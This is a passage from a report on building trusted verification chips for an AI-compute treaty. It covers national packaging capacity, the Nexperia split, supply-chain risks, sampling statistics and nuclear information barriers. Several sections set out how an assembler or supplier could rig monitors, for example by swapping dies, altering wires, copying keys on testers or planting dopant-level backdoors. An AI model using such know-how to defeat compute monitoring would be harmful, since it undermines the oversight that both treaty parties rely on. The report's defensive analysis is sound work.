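India, for example, had little commercial chip assembly and decided to build it. In February 2024, its government approved a plant in Gujarat planned by CG Power, an Indian engineering company, with Renesas of Japan and Stars Microelectronics of Thailand. The partners planned to invest about $900 million and eventually package 15 million chips a day. A pilot line that can package about half a million chips a day opened in August 2025, 18 months after approval. At full capacity, the pilot line would take 20 days to package ten million chips.

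The cost is a poor guide to what a verification line would need, because CG Power is building a commercial factory to compete worldwide. The 18 months are more informative, but that pace depended on foreign partners who already knew how to package chips. A state that distrusted every possible partner would have to train its own engineers, which would take longer.

Micron, an American memory maker, is also building an assembly plant in Gujarat. It announced the project in June 2023 at a total cost of about $2.75 billion, and 3D InCites still expected the plant to open in 2025 when it wrote early that year. The plant is meant to package Micron's own memory chips. It will add to India's share of world assembly capacity, but a foreign company will decide which chips it packages.

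Russia had to replace packaging it used to buy abroad. Baikal Electronics, which designs processors for Russian computers, ordered them already packaged from TSMC in Taiwan until February 2022, according to www1.ru's *Import substitution is difficult* (2024). Sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine then ended the arrangement, and Baikal tried to have the processors packaged in Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Half of Russian-made chips are defective* reports that Baikal turned to GS Group, in Kaliningrad, and later brought in Milandr and Mikron as well.

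Meduza's *Half the processors made by Russian computer chipmaker Baikal Electronics are reportedly* (2024) cites several anonymous sources who told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that more than half the Baikal processors assembled in Russia were defective. They blamed inadequate equipment and poorly trained staff. Tom's Hardware and www1.ru give the figure as more than half of the *batches*, which could mean that fewer chips were defective, since a plant may reject a batch that contains many good ones. Baikal's chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, told Vedomosti that some defects are normal and that he was cautiously optimistic, but he accepted that the company could not yet rely on large-scale assembly in Russia.

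One of Vedomosti's sources said that Russia could package a small number of processors but that many defects appeared in series production. For a small batch, skilled technicians can set up a machine for each part and discard the failures, but a production line has to hold the same settings through thousands of parts and several shifts.

It is unclear which package the Russian plants were trying to make. Baikal's desktop processor, the Baikal-M, has a flip-chip package with about 1,500 contacts. If that was the product, the failures are weak evidence of how well the plants would package a security chip with 32 contacts and bond wires. Such a chip would be much easier to package, and Russian companies have packaged simple chips for decades.

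Even a 50 percent failure rate would not rule out home assembly. Ten million working chips would require 20 million dies, and a government could afford the doubled wafer supply and bonding time. Chips that pass the final test but fail a year later would be a greater problem, because inspectors might not be able to tell a badly made monitor from one that the prover had disabled.

### Assembly without a chip factory

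Some countries that package chips cannot make suitable dies. The Philippines has a long-established assembly industry but apparently no commercial factory that makes logic wafers. It could package a verification chip at home but would have to import the die, so the chip would fail Cankaya's test for trusted hardware.

Malaysia is in a better position. It is known mainly for assembly and testing (SEMI, 2026), but it also has a foundry, SilTerra, which makes logic chips at 110 nanometres and larger. These processes are cheap because they are old, but they are good enough for a chip that reads sensors or signs records. Ownership complicates this too, since a Chinese investment fund bought 40 percent of SilTerra in 2021. A Malaysian government that distrusted China might want to buy the fund out before relying on the factory.

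Southeast Asia will probably remain short of chip factories. SEMI (2026) expects 64 new ones to start operating across Asia by 2029, but only six in Southeast Asia. That count includes factories for memory and power chips, so even fewer are likely to suit verification hardware.

BCG and SIA's factory shares exclude plants that process fewer than 5,000 wafers a month or use wafers smaller than 200 millimetres. Such a plant could still supply chips for a treaty. A factory processing 1,000 wafers a month would need ten months to make ten million dies of 5 by 5 millimetres, or less than two months if the dies were 2 by 2 millimetres. For example, a government laboratory in Mohali, India, makes chips at 180 nanometres, and Russia's Mikron also uses old processes.

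| Position | Examples | What the state could do at home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and large commercial assembly | China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Make and package millions of chips |
| Chip factories and mostly small assembly lines | United States | Make the dies and package small batches now; package millions after adding equipment |
| Assembly industry and limited logic production | Malaysia | Package millions of chips, and make simple dies if it accepts the factory's owners |
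| Assembly industry without a known logic factory | Philippines | Package imported dies |
| Old-process chip factories and new or unreliable assembly | India, Russia | Make simple dies; packaging in volume depends on the new lines |

### What a country with neither could do

Most countries have neither a chip factory nor an assembly line. Many also have few accelerators, so under a treaty they would mainly want to check other states, which would take far fewer chips. If such a state wanted its own monitors on 1 percent of the world's ten million accelerators, it would need 100,000 chips. One bonder could wire them, at 40 wires each, in about a week.

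A well-equipped laboratory could wire-bond dies made in a foreign factory. Placing the monitors would be harder, because a prover that could see which accelerators carried them would run a forbidden job on the rest. The verifying state would therefore have to move its monitors without warning or hide them among identical empty enclosures.

A state could also buy finished chips on the open market. FPGAs suit this because the buyer supplies the circuit design. The state could buy them through several dealers without revealing their purpose, take some apart and program the others itself. To sabotage the monitors, a manufacturer would have to alter large numbers of chips for all its customers, which would be expensive and easier to discover. The state would still be exposed to any weakness that the manufacturer builds into every chip. It could reduce that risk by using FPGAs from companies in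 rival countries and comparing their outputs.

Several small states could also share a plant. Each could send its own staff to watch the line and take random chips home to inspect. A plant making only leadframe packages would need about two wire bonders and supporting equipment to supply ten million chips a year, so the cost would be modest for a group of governments. They would have to agree on where to build it, and the host country would have more opportunities to interfere than the others.

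## Does home assembly still depend on foreign machines and materials?

A plant with two wire bonders could supply ten million simple verification chips a year, but few countries build wire bonders. The plant would also need leadframes, wire, adhesive, moulding compound and testers, and most assemblers buy at least some of these abroad. A foreign government could therefore interrupt home assembly by blocking exports of machines or materials. A hostile supplier might also try to corrupt the chips, but that risk comes from different parts of the line.

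### What the line uses

The table lists well-known suppliers and typical storage lives, which vary by product.

| Input | Leading suppliers | American source | Chinese source | How long a stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire bonders | Kulicke & Soffa (US and Singapore), ASMPT (Singapore), Shinkawa (Japan) | Kulicke & Soffa, mostly from Asian factories; Palomar for small batches | Autowell and others, mainly for aluminium wire | Ten years or more with spare parts |
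| Leadframes | Mitsui High-tec (Japan), Chang Wah (Taiwan), Haesung DS (South Korea) | Metal-etching firms, in small batches | Ningbo Kangqiang | One to two years, sealed against tarnish |
| Gold or copper wire | Heraeus (Germany), Tanaka (Japan), MK Electron (South Korea) | Ametek, on a small scale | Yantai YesNo and others | A year or more for gold; 6 to 12 months for copper |
| Die-attach adhesive | Henkel (Germany), Sumitomo Bakelite (Japan) | Epoxy Technology | Darbond | 6 to 12 months, frozen |
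| Moulding compound | Sumitomo Bakelite, Resonac (Japan) | No large producer known | Jiangsu HHCK | 6 to 12 months, refrigerated |
| Testers | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | Teradyne, Cohu | Huafeng, Changchuan | Ten years or more with spare parts |

China has a domestic source for everything in the table, though some are not as good as the foreign ones. Its weakest point is probably the ball bonder, but Chinese assemblers already own thousands of foreign bonders, and an export ban wouldn't stop those from working. The United States is strong in testers and weak in materials. Most of its foreign suppliers are in allied countries, whereas China buys from countries that might join American export controls.

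Supply is most clearly concentrated in moulding compound, where SEMI (2020) described Japanese suppliers as dominant. SEMI also reported that Chinese wire makers were improving and gaining market share, especially in China. Those findings are six years old, so China's position is probably stronger now.

A treaty programme would need little bonding wire. Ten million security chips with 40 wires each, at 2 millimetres a wire, would use 800 kilometres. SEMI put world shipments at more than 24 billion metres in 2019, which is about 800 kilometres every 18 minutes. If the wire were gold and 20 micrometres thick, it would weigh about 5 kilograms. At $4,000 a troy ounce, a price gold first reached in October 2025, the metal would cost about $620,000, or 6 cents a chip. A treaty programme could ignore that cost, though a carmaker's supplier would switch to copper to save the money.

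The other materials take up little more room. Ten million packages 5 millimetres square and 0.9 millimetres high need less than half a tonne of moulding compound, or perhaps a tonne with waste. Their leadframes weigh about as much, and the adhesive for dies of 2 by 2 millimetres weighs about 4 kilograms. Bonders also wear out their ceramic tips. If each tip lasts 500,000 wires, the job would use 800 tips, which would fit in a shoebox.

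Storage life is a bigger constraint than volume. Adhesive and moulding compound slowly harden even in the cold, and copper wire oxidises. A plant can test expired material and sometimes still use it, but a government can't buy a twenty-year supply and leave it in storage. It could replace the stock every year while trade continues. It would do better to turn the materials into finished chips before they expire, because packaged chips last for many years in sealed, dry bags. Rochester Electronics, which sells discontinued chips, depends on keeping old parts and dies usable.

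A plant that ran out of leadframes or moulding compound could also glue the die directly onto a circuit board, bond wires from it to the board, and cover the die and wires with a drop of liquid epoxy. Makers of cheap calculators have done this for decades. The result is bulkier and harder to replace, but the method needs only adhesive, wire, liquid epoxy and an ordinary circuit board.

### The Nexperia dispute

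Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese electronics company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, many of which cost a few cents. Its *Company message* (2026) reports shipments of more than 110 billion products a year. Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent most of them to China for packaging. *Nexperia ramps assembly capacity outside China* (van Gerven, 2025) puts the share of its products packaged in China at about 70 percent. The main packaging plant is in Dongguan, in southern China.

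On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister used an emergency-supply law to gain power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance problems and a threat to technological knowledge in Europe. In October, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. It also placed nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

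China then halted exports from Dongguan. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) presents the halt as a response to the Dutch intervention, but according to Lawfare it was probably a response to a change in American export controls. The two events are connected, since the United States had just extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and van Gerven writes that this rule played a major part in creating the conflict.

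Carmakers felt the effects within days. SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025) reports that manufacturers in Germany and Central Europe ran short of parts and that production lines slowed or paused. Volvo and Volkswagen warned of imminent factory closures, and Lawfare reports that European carmakers had no workaround until January 2026. Chippong (2026), a small industry website, puts Honda's losses at about 110,000 vehicles in North America and 150 billion yen.

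The Dutch side soon cut off supplies too. In a 29 October letter to customers, interim chief executive Stefan Tilger said Nexperia had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan because the local managers had broken payment terms, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia halts wafer supplies to China* (2025). The Chinese unit replied that the Dutch side owed its packaging plant 1 billion yuan, about $140 million, according to TrendForce (2025).

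The governments eased their measures within weeks. China announced export exemptions on 1 November, the United States suspended its subsidiary rule, and the Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the Dutch suspension a constructive step after China acted to restore supplies. But Nexperia remained split, with most of its wafer production on one side and most of its packaging on the other.

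#### How long the replacements took

Nexperia already had plants in Malaysia and the Philippines with spare floor space, but van Gerven reported in November 2025 that expanding them would take more than a year. As a stopgap, the company delivered wafers directly to customers, some of whom hired other firms to package them. Customers could also switch to another maker's parts, but SOAS China Institute notes that qualifying a substitute normally takes months.

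By July 2026, Nexperia had installed machines in a finished building in Malaysia and planned to double output there that year. Machines in Hamburg were still idle because the company couldn't package enough of their output. In dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026), Tilger expected the worst shortages to end by December and Hamburg to be back at full capacity within 18 to 24 months. That could be as late as July 2028, nearly three years after the split. In September, Nexperia also partnered with Tata Electronics to package some of its products in Assam, India.

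New buildings take even longer. NXP, another Dutch chipmaker, began building an assembly and test plant in Malaysia in August 2026. IO+'s *NXP breaks ground on major new chip plant in Malaysia* (2026) reports that NXP doesn't expect production to ramp up until the first quarter of 2028.

The AI boom has made the shortage worse. In November 2026, Tilger told Reuters that Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed", partly because competitors had moved capacity towards data centres. CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain* also quotes the head of STMicroelectronics as saying that some packaging companies were withdrawing from mainstream technology. Yicai Global reported in September that several makers of power chips had raised prices. Nexperia's slow recovery therefore reflects the AI boom as well as the time it takes to build packaging lines.

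The Chinese side had the opposite problem, which took about as long to solve. In November 2025 it claimed that it had found new wafer suppliers and could meet demand. But Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that wafers from its new Chinese partners only reached early production in July and August 2026. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports the company's claim that it has complete domestic supply chains for two of its product groups.

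By November, the head of Nexperia's Chinese unit claimed that the local production chain covered design, wafers and packaging, and that delivery times for some parts had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6. ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) also reports that the unit was still moving existing products to the new wafers.

#### The latest state

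The two halves are now fighting in court. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. In August, the court there froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese units until August 2029. The freeze would delay any settlement that divided the business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Nexperia has since brought its own claim for about $2 billion.

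On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's new partnerships or expansion of capacity, with fines of up to €300 million for violations. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for possible investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech accuses them of proposing to leave it the Chinese business and sell control of the rest. The officials deny seeking to divide the company. Tilger has told Reuters that the halves could still reunite.

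Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (1 December 2026) reports that Nexperia's revenue fell by only about 1 percent in 2025. The split affected just the last quarter of that year, but the fall was still small compared with the carmakers' trouble, because a missing part worth a few cents can hold up a whole car.

### What a treaty could learn from it

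Simple packaging can be a chokepoint when customers need billions of parts. Nexperia already packaged diodes at other plants, but it couldn't quickly replace a factory the size of the one in Dongguan. If Chinese plants packaged 70 percent of its 110 billion products a year, they handled about 210 million a day. At that rate, ten million verification chips would take a little over an hour. They would actually take longer, because a security chip has many more wires than a diode, but the job would still be tiny compared with Nexperia's.

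For a treaty, a packaging plant's location may matter more than who owns it. In the dispute, Nexperia's Chinese units stopped following its instructions even though it legally owned all or nearly all of them. A government that relied on its own company's packaging plant in a rival state could lose control of it in the same way.

A cut-off would do less immediate damage to a treaty than to a car industry. A car factory needs new parts every day, whereas monitors already in data centres would continue to work. The state would need new chips only to replace failures and to equip new accelerators, but new accelerators could require a much larger stock. If 1 percent of ten million monitors failed each year, one million spare chips would cover ten years of failures. If data centres also installed ten million new accelerators a year, each needing a monitor, the same stock would last about five weeks.

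A two-year reserve would then be about 20 million chips. At $5 each they would cost $100 million, compared with $600 billion for 20 million accelerators at $30,000 each. Two years is longer than the 14 months that Nexperia has spent rebuilding so far, and a verification programme would have far fewer machines to replace. The main drawback of such a large reserve is that the discovery of a security flaw in the design would make every finished chip obsolete. The state could limit the loss by keeping part of the reserve as reprogrammable FPGAs.

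The treaty would also have to settle what happens if the monitors run out. If new accelerators may run without them, a state could use a shortage as an excuse to escape monitoring. If accelerators must wait for monitors and the verifier supplies the chips, the verifier could slow its rival's AI industry by delivering late. Storing a reserve in the prover's country in advance would reduce both problems, but the verifier would need sealed containers and a way to check them.

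### Which foreign supplies could compromise a chip

The Nexperia dispute began with supply but soon affected trust too. Z2Data's *Impact Report* says that the Dutch headquarters would no longer guarantee the authenticity or quality of parts from its China plant as of 13 October 2025. Headquarters had lost oversight of the plant, which is a reason for doubt but not evidence of tampering. A state would have the same doubt about verification chips from a factory it no longer controlled, and more reason to expect tampering.

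Home assembly removes that problem but still requires foreign inputs, which differ greatly in how a hostile supplier could exploit them. A **leadframe** contains no circuits, and inspectors who measure it, X-ray it and cut up samples would probably find anything hidden inside. Bonding wire is simpler still. A supplier could deliver a bad alloy that breaks early, but the wire couldn't copy a secret key.

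**Moulding compound** is harder to check because its chemistry can make chips fail long after assembly. In the early 2000s, a Sumitomo Bakelite compound containing red phosphorus, a flame retardant, caused chips from several makers to short-circuit in service, with the best-known failures in Fujitsu hard drives. The chips had passed their factory tests, and the failures were apparently accidental. A hostile supplier could try something similar to disable a rival's monitors after a year or two. Long tests in hot, damp conditions would help to catch this, and a state could use compounds from two suppliers so that one bad recipe couldn't disable every monitor.

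**Bonding machines** contain software that a supplier could program to make weak joints. The assembler can detect weak joints by X-raying random chips and pulling on sample wires until they break. The supplier could also use the software to stop production, for example by refusing to renew a licence.

In March 2026, Nexperia's Chinese unit claimed that it could not resume production because headquarters had cut off its computer access. Nexperia (2026) denied this, saying that it had locked no manufacturing systems and that the Chinese unit had fixed any side effects within hours. No independent account seems to exist. A plant can avoid this risk by buying machines that need neither a network connection nor a licence that expires.

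The tester is the most sensitive foreign machine on the line, because it may handle the chip's secret keys. Malicious software on the tester could copy those keys, which would let a rival forge reports from an otherwise genuine monitor. The software could also pass chips that should fail. Inspecting the finished chip wouldn't reveal that a key had been copied, because copying leaves the chip unchanged.

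Disconnecting the tester from the internet helps, but a service technician could still carry the keys out on a disk. It is safer to have each chip generate its own private key and give the tester only the matching public key, which anyone may see. The designers would have to ensure that no test mode can read the private key and that the chip's random-number generator isn't predictable.

The state could also build its own tester. A Teradyne or Advantest machine finds faults quickly in complicated chips, but a security processor with 32 contacts and a slow serial connection needs a much simpler tester. An FPGA board, a power supply and a socket could check its main functions and handle the keys. The foreign tester could still check for electrical faults beforehand, while the chip contained no secrets.

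## Does assembling a chip at home make it trustworthy to both sides?

A state that packages its own verification chips and loads the keys on its own tester has good reason to trust them, but its rival doesn't. A treaty needs both states to accept the chips' results.

Suppose a treaty between the United States and China places a monitor in a Chinese data centre, with China as the prover and the United States as the verifier. If an American plant packaged the monitor, China has to worry that it copies model weights, or that someone in Washington can use it to shut down the accelerators. If a Chinese plant packaged it, the United States has to worry that it will report a rack as idle during a forbidden training run. In an American data centre, the United States is the prover and the two countries' worries are reversed.

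"Every party packages its own chips" can therefore mean that each state packages the monitors for its own data centres, or that it packages the monitors it sends to its rival's data centres.

| Who assembles the monitor | Prover's fear: spying or sabotage | Verifier's fear: false readings |
|---|---|---|
| The prover | Mostly gone | Remains |
| The verifier | Remains | Mostly gone until the monitor enters the prover's building |
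| A third state | Remains if that state might help the verifier or spy for itself | Remains if that state might help the prover |
| A joint team | Smaller, because the prover watches the line | Smaller, because the verifier watches the line |

The table reads "mostly" because home assembly doesn't cover the design, the silicon or the foreign materials and testers. A monitor packaged by the verifier also spends years in a building the prover controls. O'Gara and colleagues describe one defence, an enclosure whose physical structure generates an encryption key, so damaging it makes the data inside unreadable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats such enclosures as a helpful extra layer and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will also watch the hardware.

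Ilhan and colleagues suggest that neutral third-party authorities could help check how factories make chips. A neutral inspector is easier to imagine than a neutral packager. Malaysia has the packaging plants, but any country that packaged monitors for both powers would be an obvious target for their intelligence services. Observers on a joint packaging line could seal the boxes of dies, film the machines and count what goes in and comes out. They couldn't tell by eye which circuit is on a die, so they would still have to send samples to a laboratory.

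### What a dishonest assembler could change

Besides swapping the die or adding a second one, a dishonest assembler could change the connections. If the assembler leaves out a required wire, or connects a pad that should stay unused, the die is still genuine and even a perfect scan of its circuits would find nothing wrong. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point about accelerators, where an attacker may find a weakness at the chip's interfaces with the memory or the interposer without altering the chip itself.

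*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers backdoors added during design, fabrication or packaging a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks on individual chips, because a backdoor can spread through a whole production run. But a change to every chip is also easier to find, since any sample will contain it. The paper uses the same standard as nuclear safeguards, under which an attack doesn't have to be impossible as long as it leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

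The type of package affects what inspectors can see. In a leadframe package, X-rays show each gold wire running from the die to its contact, so inspectors can spot a missing or extra wire. Copper wires are fainter, and aluminium ones are barely visible. Inspectors can usually detect a second die by its wires, but a substituted die with the same pads looks normal until they destroy the part to examine it.

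The connections in a flip-chip package are harder to trace because they run through several overlapping layers of the substrate, but the die is easier to inspect. Its back faces up, and silicon lets near-infrared light through. If there is no metal lid, an infrared camera can see the larger blocks of the circuit, though not individual transistors, without damaging the chip.

The parties could also choose a wire-bond package that is easy to inspect. Some older memory chips came in ceramic packages with a quartz window, so that engineers could erase them with ultraviolet light. Through such a window, an inspector could compare the top of every verification die with a reference photograph. The inspector would easily spot a crude substitution but couldn't see changes in the lower layers, and the package would cost more than moulded plastic.

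FPGAs offer some protection against changes that inspectors miss. Petrie and Aarne note that engineers can load the same logic onto an FPGA in many equivalent arrangements. An assembler that hid a circuit in the chip wouldn't know which part of the chip would later handle the keys or the readings, so many hidden circuits would be impractical.

### Comparing chips from different makers

If neither side trusts the other's chip, they could install both and compare the readings. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting a device with several guarantee processors from different manufacturers. The processors would run the same instructions, and the device would compare their outputs. Safety-critical electronics already use a similar technique, called lock-step, to catch faults. With three processors, the device could act on the answer that two of them share.

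Suppose each processor has a probability q of being rigged, independently of the others, and that rigged processors give the same false answer. The chance that at least two of the three are rigged, so that the false answer wins, is:

3q²(1 − q) + q³

If each processor has an independent 5 percent chance of being rigged, the chance that at least two of the three are rigged is about 0.7 percent. But the chance that at least one is rigged rises to 14 percent. Petrie and Aarne warn that extra processors may increase the risk that a single compromised one sabotages the accelerator. A rigged processor that is always outvoted can still do damage, for example by short-circuiting a power supply it shares with the others.

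The formula also assumes that the manufacturers are independent, which is doubtful under a treaty between two rivals. The United States could supply one processor and China another, but the maker of the third would decide every dispute. If the third came from an American ally, China would expect to lose those votes. Baker and colleagues make the same reservation about running a calculation on devices from different suppliers, which can expose a backdoor only if the suppliers aren't coordinating.

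There is little evidence that diversity works in practice. Cankaya's draft cites SAFER PATH, a research design in which a small trusted component divides a program among untrusted commercial processors. The design relies on the processors being physically different, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it demonstrated the architecture but not the benefit of mixing manufacturers.

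With only two chips, there is no tie-breaker when they disagree. If an accelerator needs approval from both chips to run, the verifier can stop the prover's data centre by having its own chip withhold approval. If one approval is enough, the prover can have its own chip approve anything. A treaty meant only to gather evidence can avoid this choice by letting the accelerator run and reporting both chips' readings, but people then have to settle the disagreements.

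Paired chips could produce many mismatches. Cankaya's draft notes that a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If ten million pairs of chips each disagreed by accident once in ten years, investigators would receive about 2,700 false alarms a day. The draft calls for extensive testing beforehand to identify the usual false alarms, and for an agreed series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

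Some readings are easier to compare than others. Two chips that hash the same data must produce the same result, but two power sensors never match perfectly, so the parties would have to allow a margin. With a margin of 1 percent, a party could hide the power use of about 1,000 accelerators in a data centre that has 100,000. Rerun AI calculations fall between these two cases. Different chips may round numbers differently, but according to the draft, a system called Verde gets identical results from several kinds of NVIDIA processor by fixing the order of the arithmetic.

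Comparison does little about spying. A chip that copies a secret key while reporting everything correctly will always agree with its partner.

### Letting the other side choose samples

Another arrangement needs only one set of chips. One side packages them all, and the other side picks some at random and takes them apart to inspect them. The side that packages the chips mustn't know in advance which ones the other side will pick.

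Neither side would want the other to control which chips the inspectors take. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol to produce random numbers for network traffic, and the same procedure could select chips. Each side chooses a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the serial numbers of the chips the inspectors take. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number wouldn't match the commitment. The treaty would have to count a refusal to reveal as a violation. Otherwise, the side that reveals second could cancel any selection it disliked.

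If a fraction p of the chips are altered, and the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens, the chance that n samples include at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing a sample of 300 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip if 1 percent of the chips are altered, but only a 0.3 percent chance if one in 100,000 is. The next table applies this calculation to ten million chips.

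| Altered chips in ten million | Chance that 300 samples catch one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 295,000 |
| 1 | 0.003% | 9.5 million |

The last two rows account for inspectors never drawing the same chip twice, which matters once they take a noticeable share of the stock.

#### Why sampling helps the verifier more

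A prover that wants to hide a large training run has to falsify many readings. With one monitor per accelerator, hiding a run the size of Llama 3's would take 16,000 altered monitors out of ten million, or 0.16 percent. The verifier would have a 38 percent chance of finding at least one of these with 300 samples, and a 95 percent chance with about 1,900. If the verifier had intelligence placing the run at a single site with 100,000 accelerators, 18 samples from that site would give the same 95 percent chance. Inspectors should take the samples from machines in use, since the prover could otherwise pass the factory inspection and swap the monitors later.

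A verifier may need only one altered chip to steal a model, because one copy of the weights is enough, and a stolen encryption key can be enough to get it. The prover would have to destroy nearly all the monitors to be confident that none had been altered. Sampling still protects the prover against large-scale sabotage, because disabling a tenth of a country's accelerators through their monitors would require altering about a tenth of the monitors.

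Deterrence follows the same pattern. Cankaya's draft adopts a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a party that wants to stay hidden won't cheat if:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be only slightly greater than the gain if the chance of detection is 95 percent, but more than 330 times greater if the chance is 0.3 percent. A treaty might impose penalties on that scale for some violations, but stealing the world's best AI model could be worth a great deal to a state.

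Sampling works best when the prover packages the monitors and the verifier samples them, because the prover has little to fear from chips it made itself and the verifier is looking for the kind of cheating that sampling detects well. This is home assembly in the sense that each state packages the monitors for its own data centres. Cankaya's draft has the opposite rule, that the party relying on a chip has to make it.

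#### What the laboratory has to find

These percentages hold only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognise only one in ten, they need ten times as many samples. If their equipment can't detect a particular alteration, more samples won't help.

In the examination Baker and colleagues describe, technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. They check that the photographs match the published layout, and that the layout matches the published design. They also have to show that the design itself contains no backdoor, which the photographs can't establish. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest splitting the work among several copies of the chip, each stripped to a different layer. Inspectors could also examine only the part that handles security.

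Imaging a chip under a microscope is much faster if the chip was made with an older manufacturing process, because the features are larger. Suppose a microscope records 20 million pixels a second and the die is 5 millimetres square. At 28 nanometres, with pixels 5 nanometres wide, one layer would take about 14 hours. At 180 nanometres, pixels 30 nanometres wide would be enough, and a layer would take 23 minutes. For 300 chips with ten layers each, one microscope would need almost five years at 28 nanometres and about seven weeks at 180. A verification chip that only reads sensors and signs records could use the older process.

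Experts disagree about how much an electron microscope can find. Cankaya's draft cites hidden circuits that researchers created by changing the impurities in the silicon, without adding gates or changing the layout. It calls them nearly impossible to detect even under the microscope. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research suggesting that removing layers from selected parts of a chip might reveal even hidden analog circuits. An assembler can't change the impurities in a finished die, but it could still swap in a die that a hostile factory had made this way, so a state with only packaging plants would be vulnerable.

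Baker and colleagues combine sampling with other safeguards. Their "mutual vetting" includes shared design and supervised production, and they also want the prover to limit how much data a monitor can send and to check what it sends. In many cases this would mean keeping the monitors off the internet, so the verifier would have no easy way to collect stolen data or send a sabotage command to thousands of chips at once. These limits protect the prover from a single altered chip that sampling would probably miss.

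### Two devices from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspections have raised the same two fears for decades. Suppose a country says that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, and an inspector wants to check. A radiation detector could help, but its full readings might reveal how the warhead works. Engineers therefore put the detector's electronics behind an information barrier, which processes the readings and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. The host country still fears that the equipment will leak or store the secret data, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a green light.

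Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007. They designed an information barrier around a germanium detector, which measures the energies of gamma rays precisely enough to identify the material that emits them. The device was meant to confirm that weapons-grade plutonium was present without showing the measurements. At an exercise in Norway in 2009, the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed country and the British played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

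The project showed that Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, could agree on a design and use a prototype in a realistic inspection. It was a friendly test, since the two countries are allies. It also did not solve the assembly problem. An inspector who helped write the design still has to confirm that the finished box matches it after the host has had a chance to tamper with the box. Building several identical boxes would help, because inspectors could choose one to use and take others home to dismantle.

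In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University published a different approach, an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. The device records gamma rays with a sodium iodide detector and compares their energies with a template from a reference object. In the laboratory, the prototype could make these measurements and comparisons on radioactive test sources.

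Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502 because the processor dates from 1975, when nobody could have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. It has only about 3,500 transistors, each large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. A 28-nanometre die 5 millimetres square could hold around 300 million transistors.

Original 6502s are wire-bonded chips in 40-pin packages, so the device shows that such chips can do useful verification work. Buyers can find 6502s second-hand that were made long before anyone had a reason to rig them, so their trustworthiness doesn't depend on where they were assembled. Counterfeits are possible, so inspectors would still need to open samples.

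The 6502 is too slow for most AI monitoring. It could probably hash about a kilobyte a second, enough to record a two-byte power reading 100 times a second. A 100-gigabit network link carries more than ten million times as much data as the chip could hash, and the parties to a treaty would not find ten million working original chips. Using one processor for each rack or building would take far fewer.

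No treaty has adopted either device. Cankaya's draft says that three decades of research have not produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple custom chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronic systems. The work on information barriers therefore supports small, slow verification chips, but gives little reason to expect the United States and China to agree on a fast one.

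### A boundary made of glass

In Cankaya's scheme, each side relies on its own chips, and the only parts that both have to trust are simple optical ones, which is why the scheme is nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter". The perimeter runs between the two sides' electronics rather than along the walls of the data centre, because the verifier's chips are inside the prover's building.

The most important part is the optical splitter, which gives each side a copy of the signal. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so inspectors can check it under a microscope. If they need to destroy one to be sure, the prover can replace it quickly.

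Monitoring then works as follows:

1. A splitter or tap gives the verifier's device a copy of the traffic crossing the edge of the monitored computers.
2. The device hashes the traffic and sends out the hashes and nothing else.
3. Another splitter gives the prover a copy of those hashes. The prover calculates its own from the same traffic and checks that they match.
4. The hashes pass through equipment belonging to the prover, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back again. This removes anything hidden in the colour or phase of the light, and sending the hashes in batches or at random intervals removes messages hidden in the timing.
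5. A last splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, so that it can check that the prover's equipment changed nothing.

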